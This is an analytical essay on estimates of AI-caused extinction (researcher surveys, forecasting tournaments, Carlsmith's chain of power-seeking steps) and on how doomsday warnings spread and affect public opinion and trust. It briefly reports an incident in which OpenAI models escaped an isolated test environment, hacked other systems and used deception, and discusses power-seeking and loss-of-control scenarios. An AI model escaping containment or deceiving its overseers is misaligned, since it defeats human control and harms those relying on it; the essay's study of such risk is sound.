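| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are far higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Two people can correctly report results from the same question, one saying that AI researchers see a 16% risk and the other that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk. Both figures include the risk of permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, because the direct questions cover both.

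The answers about loss of control are also inconsistent with the others. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from all AI causes together. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates. Different people answered each question, but with samples this large, chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a much more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

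Critics also often object to the low response rate. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and saw no sign of a large bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows what the people who didn't respond think about extinction.

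Knowing how to build AI may not make someone good at predicting its effects, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In 2023, their respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Less than three years later, as Klainerman recounts, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Although the forecast was about capability rather than danger, it is a reason to be careful with the same people's estimates for the next hundred years.

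By now the survey is mainly evidence of what researchers thought in 2023. According to the version that Grace and colleagues published in a journal in October 2025, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% between the last two surveys. Alarm therefore did not rise steadily over that period. When a forum user asked for newer results in AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that those of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still compared the views of an audience at Harvard with the 2023 figures.

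### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events, such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought them together with specialists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022 and described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants argued with each other for months and competed for prizes. Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts of the distant risks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, a much narrower outcome than the one in the researchers' survey.

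In one forecasting exercise, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider the exercise the most carefully executed of its kind, but point out that the AI experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

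The Institute then asked 22 people from opposite sides to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A reader who wants a single number has to choose how to combine them. The simple average is about 10%, roughly six times the 1.7% given by the geometric mean of the odds, which averages on a logarithmic scale. The simple average makes sense for a reader who thinks one group is right but has no idea which, while the geometric mean makes more sense for a reader who thinks both groups are making noisy guesses at the same quantity.

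By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results that language models achieved on three tests, while superforecasters had given 7% to 20%.

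This makes the superforecasters' 0.38% less credible, at least to the extent that they based it on slow progress. It does not show that the true risk is higher, because a person can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it. The same caution applies to pessimists whose forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters whose median predictions for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from machines that outperform people at everything. Their accuracy about the tests is much stronger evidence for their view of how fast AI will improve than for their view of what will result.

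The question changed again in a newer panel, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. That would be over 800 million deaths, but most of humanity could survive. These forecasts should therefore be higher than forecasts of extinction, and a reader comparing them directly with the 2022 figures could easily mistake the change of question for growing alarm.

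### Multiplying the steps

Instead of guessing at the whole catastrophe, a forecaster can divide it into conditions and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power (65%).
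2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still seem attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%).
5. This goes far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently (40%).
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

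Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Small disagreements about the steps can produce a large disagreement about the result. If one person gives each of six conditions an 80% chance, the product is 26%. If another gives each a 60% chance, it is under 5%. Both would call each step probable, but their results differ more than fivefold. In Carlsmith's calculation, changing the two 40% estimates to 80% would raise the total from 5% to about 21%.

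A common objection is that long chains bias the result downwards, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are usually reluctant to give a step a probability as high as 98%, and lower figures reduce the product. When estimating a step, they may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already caused enormous damage by seeking power, precautions have failed badly, so the chance that they fail again should be higher than it seems today. A chain also describes only one route to catastrophe, so it leaves out any disaster that skips a step.

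How someone divides up the problem can even reverse the answer. Suppose humanity must meet six conditions to survive, such as solving alignment in time and preventing a reckless race. If each has an 80% chance, survival has a 26% chance and doom has 74%. The arithmetic is the same as before, but this time the long chain makes catastrophe look likely. The objection to multiplication is therefore that it lowers the probability of whichever outcome a forecaster describes as needing many things to happen, whether that is doom or survival.

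Some forecasters try to include their uncertainty about each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and argues that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. When estimates for the steps range over several orders of magnitude, a few very high combinations can dominate a simple average, so Bates thinks "means are misleading". But his own result depends on how he combines the estimates, and in the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, he accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for the simple average.

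The main advantage of a chain of probabilities over a number from an interview is that critics can find the step they disagree with. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can replace Carlsmith's 40% with 5% and see how the final estimate changes.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a well-supported theory or a record of good forecasts, and that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have none of this support.

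There are no similar past events to count. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. Data on the harm AI has done so far do not solve the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous writer titotal notes that a trend in deaths from AI, if anyone could establish one, would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. But that trend would describe current technology rather than the future systems people fear.

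Astronomers have a sound theory for estimating the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also calculate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. There is no equivalent theory for AI, because the unknowns include future inventions and the decisions of governments.

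A forecaster can have a good record on other questions and still greatly exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Everyday questions would hardly reveal the difference, and under one common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high on average, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in AI safety circles.

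A precise probability can hide how it was produced, and a reader could easily take it for a measurement. For example, one paper that Bareis and colleagues reviewed speculates that AI agents built on language models could reduce the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears.

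Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the exact figures is convincing. It gives less support to their view that governments should not restrict AI development and that doing so would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but someone who believes that AI companies are endangering everyone without their consent will think the burden lies with the companies.

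### The case for using them anyway

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defended forecasting in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and disclosed her interest in the outcome. She argues that probabilities are useful even for rare or unique events because they complement scenarios and verbal descriptions, and because they make forecasters accountable by letting others track who predicts AI progress well. Her accountability argument is stronger for AI progress than for extinction, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give.

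A better reason to use numbers is that governments have to decide whether to let companies build superintelligence. If they allow it, they are treating the risk as low enough to accept, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. Words like "unlikely" and "serious" still involve guesswork, and they make disagreements harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give an example. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought a techno-optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower, a disagreement they might have missed if she had used only the label.

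A government can sometimes act without an exact figure. It can work out how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, and check whether the serious estimates are clearly above or below that level. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to an expected loss of about 30 million lives, which would probably be enough to justify a fairly inexpensive measure, such as outside testing of new models. But a ban on superintelligence would also give up large benefits, so the decision might depend on whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, which the surveys, tournaments and calculations cannot determine.

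### What 10% means outside the laboratory

Axios's comparison with an aircraft shows how the meaning of a p(doom) changes in public. An airline's accident rate is a frequency, calculated by counting flights and crashes, so a rate of 10% would mean that one flight in ten had crashed. Hubinger's figure describes how strongly he expects something that has never happened, so there is nothing to count. Another researcher with the same evidence could give 1% or 50% without making an obvious mistake.

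Colleagues in a laboratory know that a 10% probability of doom can express deep uncertainty. A listener used to accident statistics may assume that a safety department has tested the system and found a one-in-ten failure rate, and so think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

But the listener is right that deep uncertainty doesn't make a danger more acceptable, and people in the laboratories can lose sight of this. If an airline's head of safety said that a completely new kind of aircraft had a 10% chance of crashing, and explained that the figure was only a rough guess, most passengers would still refuse to board.

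Figures also tend to lose their details as people repeat them. Axios refers in its opening lines to odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" of "AI catastrophe", then separates Hinton's estimate of extinction from Amodei's estimate of the chance that things go badly. Someone who reads only the opening lines could conclude that the experts roughly agree on the odds of a single event.

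## How doomsday claims spread and change beliefs

Hubinger gave his 10% estimate in support of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic early in September 2026 and warned on the social network X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), though it is harder to tell how many people it convinced. Two earlier warnings from safety researchers leaving the same companies had reached far fewer people, and comparing the three gives some idea of what helps such a claim spread.

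### Three resignations

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew roughly a million views in 48 hours. Coxon had at least 16 times as many views as Leike and perhaps a hundred times as many as Sharma.

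These counts are rough. Sharma's covers only two days, and X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen, so one person can account for several views without reading the post. Lichtenberg treats views as people when he writes of "over 100 million accounts". But the same problems affect all three counts and could hardly produce a sixteenfold gap. Axios gave a similar figure for Coxon, over 110 million.

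To a reader outside the industry, Leike's post is rather different from Coxon's, though Lichtenberg calls them nearly identical. Leike accused a company of neglecting safety, while Coxon told readers that their own lives were at stake. Sharma's warning was alarming but vague. These differences in content may explain some of the gap in how the warnings were received.

### Why Coxon's post spread

Hubinger and the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton backed Coxon's account while still working at Anthropic. Benton called it "broadly accurate". Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". That makes sense, because a head of research who confirms the story and stays in his job is harder to dismiss as disgruntled than a departing employee.

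Endorsement can't be the whole explanation, though. An open letter of July 2026 urged the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. The letter had more supporters than Coxon, and more senior ones, but it had far less effect. Its request was also much milder than a warning about readers' lives. Endorsement may also partly result from attention, since colleagues are more likely to comment on a post that people are already discussing.

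Lichtenberg also points to anger over data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI systems. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was tracking opposition to them. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) describes a March poll in which 65% opposed any AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. By the time Coxon resigned, two polls had found that at least 71% opposed local data centres. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, had also moved to pause or restrict it.

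None of those complaints is about extinction. It is plausible that people who already resent AI companies will more readily believe the worst about them, but Lichtenberg's only evidence is that the resentment came first. That resentment may explain why a warning took off in 2026 and not in 2024. It doesn't explain why Coxon's post took off and the July letter did not, because opinion on data centres had turned months before either appeared.

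People also had more reason to be afraid. The July letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated testing environment, and Axios notes that within a year AI had become much better at acting autonomously, hacking and speeding up AI research. Someone who ignored Leike in 2024 and believed Coxon in 2026 may just have been responding to better evidence.

### Cascades

Lichtenberg's least flattering explanation is the availability cascade, a concept from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so more people hear it. Politicians can join in without having studied the subject. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". His remark became a news story and gave people another reason to think the danger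 was real.

Lichtenberg also describes information cascades, in which people copy others because they reasonably assume that the others know something. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning that is as likely to be true as false, and each has a private hint that is right two times out of three. The first two people have hints that the warning is true, and say they believe it. The third person's hint suggests it is false, but two hints against one still make the odds two to one that the warning is true, so the third person believes it too. Everyone after that is in the same position. A million people may agree because of two hints. If the warning is false, there is a one in nine chance that the first two hints will both be wrong.

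The same thing can happen to a true warning, as Lichtenberg points out about availability cascades. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore poor evidence that he was right and no evidence that he was wrong. Indifference can spread the same way. If the first two people ignore a warning, everyone after them has a reason to ignore it, so the quiet reception of Leike's and Sharma's warnings is weak evidence of their merit either way.

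Hubinger, Marks and Benton joined in with inside knowledge of their own rather than copying others, so their support added some information. But they work at the same company and discuss the same research, so they are not fully independent witnesses. Lichtenberg doesn't test whether a cascade took place. Testing this afterwards would be hard, because a cascade can look the same from outside as many people each weighing the evidence for themselves.

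### What people say they fear

Many people presumably looked at Coxon's post to laugh at it, so its view count doesn't show how many believed it. Polls come closer to measuring belief, but their results depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a YouGov survey published earlier that year, only 41% were concerned that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

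| Poll | Time in 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | March | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | May–June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |
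| Jain | May–June | The voter's two most important issues | 6% name AI |

"A technology" includes AI, nuclear weapons and every other technology, so if people answered consistently, YouGov's figure should be at least as high as Quinnipiac's. The polls were six months apart, with many warnings in between, which may account for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the verbs in the questions. Almost anything "could potentially threaten" human survival, and a person can be somewhat concerned about that while thinking it very unlikely.

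Jain's figures also suggest that believing AI will probably end humanity does little to make people treat it as a political priority. Of all voters, 27% thought AI extinction likely, and 25% thought it likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of voters, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, who put AI in their top two, compared with 6% of voters as a whole. Some respondents may have picked "likely" without much thought, and others may expect extinction but see nothing their vote could do about it.

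Responses to Quinnipiac's other questions suggest that much of the concern is about what people might do with AI. 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow development down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. This preference fits a belief that something might go badly wrong better than a conviction that everyone will die.

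### Whether opinion moved in September

If Coxon's post changed many minds, answers to the same question should differ before and after it. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the share answering "more harm" rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. At the end of September it was 53%. The increase came before Coxon's warning and seems to have stopped by then.

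Polls about the pace of AI show no jump either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The Associated Press report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), lists the answers as 64% "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, but Pew let people answer "not sure". Without the 16% who did, the share was 75%. YouGov (2026) gives 71% for May. Differences in the people reached and the questions asked, even if small, are a more likely reason for the decline from 75% to 71% to 64% than a fall in worry during the year.

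These are poor tests of a warning about extinction, however, because a person who already thought AI was moving too fast could become much more frightened without changing that answer. YouGov's polls do suggest some change in opinion. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed that month's warnings. But YouGov (2025) had already found an increase since March of that year in the share of Americans who worried that AI would end the human race. To separate Coxon's effect from that trend, a pollster would need answers to the same question about extinction from August and late September. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare.

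Over a longer period, the clearest change is that concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives, which a general rise in fear would not explain. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast (76% to 54%), though about eight in ten adults overall said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

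General concern about AI was already high in 2023, when 76% of American voters in one poll thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac found much the same result, 73%, for a similar idea. The public may have learned in September 2026 that AI researchers shared a worry most people already had in some form.

### Experiments with news stories

Polls record what people think but can't show which messages changed their minds, so researchers have to give different messages to different people and compare their responses. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment in a national survey, one group read one sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Another read that it could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The warning changed support for developing AI very little. Support was 55% in the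 first group, 59% in the second and 58% among people who read neither message. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

A longer text had more effect in a survey experiment with 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, others read one of similar length on its benefits, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points compared with the control group, while the article on benefits raised it by 0.24. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits did not reduce it.

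This is good evidence that people's opinions of AI were still easy to change in 2024, and easier to worsen than to improve. But the negative article dealt with jobs, health care, public safety and education, so the study didn't test a doomsday projection. The article also combined several arguments, so nobody can tell which of them changed opinions. The researchers measured the effects right after people read it. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read, so the groups may have differed slightly in attentiveness.

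### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message three or four times on average.

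Of the six kinds of message, those about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Internet searches fit this pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the Statement on AI Risk and other well-publicised warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

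They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that they cannot connect to their own lives. The third fits the results best. If people avoided all reminders of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but these did moderately well. Messages about children did well, even though much of their emotional force came from suicides.

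The method forces people to choose between messages, which is useful for a campaign with room for only one. But it measures only relative strength, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. With three messages to a theme, one badly written sentence can also lower the average. Trippenbach and colleagues say this happened to mental health, where a single line about AI as a therapist accounted for most of the drop. Different sentences about extinction might therefore have done better.

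Their prediction that warnings of extinction would not mobilise the public looks weaker after September 2026, when such a warning got senators from both parties talking. They could reply that a week of attention does not amount to a public movement. They had made the same point about the scenario *AI 2027*, which drew a lot of media coverage but little public action.

### A concrete incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests one way the abstract danger became easier to believe. In dial tests, focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held two rounds with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, the first at the end of July 2026 and the second in August.

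In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

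This fits the argument that people need an example before they can take an unfamiliar danger seriously. It also makes sense that an event would persuade people who distrust executives, since they don't have to rely on the word of someone with something to sell. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an open admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the incident.

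In the first round, participants also supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for regulation might therefore get such policies adopted without persuading people that AI could cause extinction.

### An hour with a pessimist

Trippenbach and colleagues tested single sentences, which may not be a fair test of an argument that takes a while to explain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* looks at what happened when people heard the full case. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

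Attendees answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. It included the question about extinction or severe disempowerment from the large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the study, added an instruction to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded, and had attendees choose from seven ranges instead of writing their own answer. About 180 people attended, and the study covers the 89 who completed both surveys.

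The average answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most participants (61%) gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. The median rose more, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range stands for its midpoint. The average is a better measure of the change because, with ranges this wide, the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle move to the next range.

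| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, and their confidence in their answers also grew most. They may have just learned arguments that the others had already taken into account, or they may have known fewer objections and found an expert with a book-length case hard to resist. The experts' small drop comes from two people, so it means very little.

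The audience was unusually interested in the subject, having chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of them put the risk at around 50% or higher before Soares spoke. The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of wanting to agree with a speaker who is still in the room. The researchers didn't ask participants again later, and the six-point change might have faded. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions was gone some months later.

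### Why the results differ

| Test | Audience | What people saw or heard | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* | National sample | One sentence | Support for developing AI |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | 3,165 Americans | About 400 words | Beliefs about AI and support for it |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Short messages, four at a time | Which message would most move people to act |
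| Engagious | Focus groups of conservatives and liberals | A scripted argument | Reactions while listening |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at a book talk | About an hour of talk and questions | Estimated risk, confidence and priority |

The Harvard result and the test of 18 messages can both be right. A case for extinction changed beliefs in the first, and extinction was the weakest theme in the second, but a talk can raise someone's estimate of the risk without making them write to a senator. Jain's voters who expect extinction but vote on other issues are an example. Concern is different from both estimating the risk and acting on it, because people can be concerned about something they think improbable, as most passengers are about a plane crash during heavy turbulence.

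Length of exposure probably also matters. One sentence barely moved anyone, 400 words moved people somewhat, and an hour moved newcomers by about 10 points. This is only a guess, because the tests differ in so many other ways. A fair test would randomly assign people to a sentence, an article or a talk on the same argument. The year of each test matters too, because the world changed between them. Trippenbach and colleagues did their fieldwork nine months before the Hugging Face incident came to light, when a message about losing control of AI had to rely on hypothetical events. If they repeated the test now with a message about that incident, existential risk might no longer come last.

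Several of the testers also want a particular political outcome. Soares campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, and he co-wrote the study that measured his own effect as a speaker. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say openly that they want to mobilise the public. Engagious names no sponsor, but it set out to find a persuasive case for "safety guardrails", and it judged the optimistic script it tested against this case to be full of weak arguments. A stronger optimistic script might have done better. The people who ran the academic experiments and national polls have no such obvious stake.

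A researcher's stake in the outcome matters more for some results than for others. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, yet they reported that talking about it works badly. This is not the result people in their position would most want, although it does support the campaign strategy they recommend. Soares had good reason to hope that his talk would be convincing, but his study is still useful because it includes enough detail to show that most of the audience did not change their answer.

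## What the projections do to trust

A doomsday warning could affect trust in AI systems, the companies that build them, governments and the person giving the warning. Pollsters have measured all of these attitudes, but the evidence on how warnings affect them is indirect, because no published randomised study appears to have measured trust in AI, AI companies or governments after people heard a doomsday message.

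### Routes from a warning to trust

Doomsday warnings make AI seem dangerous, so people trust it less. But they also describe AI as extremely capable, and people tend to rely on capable things. A patient who hears that AI could outwit humanity might reasonably expect it to be good at reading an X-ray.

A warning can also change what people think of the speaker. As with Hubinger's estimate, some listeners may take the warning as candour, some as marketing, and some as a confession of recklessness. The last two interpretations both lower trust in the speaker, but listeners who see marketing will doubt the danger, while those who see a confession will believe in it.

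| What the warning does | Trust in AI systems | Trust in the speaker | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes AI seem dangerous | Falls | Little direct change | People follow AI's advice less, even on everyday questions |
| Makes AI seem powerful | Rises, at least for hard tasks | Little direct change | People rate AI's abilities higher and rely on it more |
| Makes the speaker seem candid | Falls if listeners believe the warning | Rises | The effect is larger when the speaker has something to lose |
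| Makes the speaker seem to be selling | Little change | Falls | Listeners doubt the danger too |
| Makes the speaker seem to be confessing | Falls | Falls | Listeners believe the danger and want outsiders in control |

To separate these effects, a researcher could give the same warning to three randomly chosen groups. It would be attributed to an AI company's chief executive in one group, an employee who has just resigned in another, and a university scientist in the third. A fourth group would read an unrelated text. Participants would then rate the danger, AI's abilities, the speaker's honesty, and their trust in the company and in government. Finally, they would answer some questions with advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong, which would show how much they rely on it in practice. Asking only "Do you trust AI?" would not be enough, because increases in perceived danger and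 perceived ability could cancel each other out.

### Perceived risk and trust in 2023

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The sample matched the population on age, education, income and several other characteristics. Respondents answered most questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging each person's agreement with four statements. Average agreement was 4.39 that AI may harm the respondent personally, 4.94 that it may harm people in the United States, and 5.07 that it may harm future generations. Agreement that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" averaged 3.86, the only average below the midpoint of the scale.

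They measured three kinds of trust:

- Trust in AI systems (average 3.91) combines trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.
- Trust in companies (3.34) combines a general rating with two questions: whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions.
- Trust in government (4.24) combines a general rating, which averaged only 3.09, with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

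The published average for the question about creators' control, 4.84, looks like a copying error. It is the same as the average for one of the government questions, and working back from the overall figure for companies gives about 3.4.

In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that trust falls in a perfect linear relationship as perceived risk rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The other two columns show the change in support for a policy, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the factor on the left. They come from regressions that control for the table's other factors and for age, gender, politics and similar characteristics.

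| | Correlation with perceived risk | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI systems | −0.43 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.39 | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government, three questions | −0.12 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in government, general rating only | −0.31 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | +0.59 |

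(The row for the general rating comes from a separate regression. The others come from one model.)

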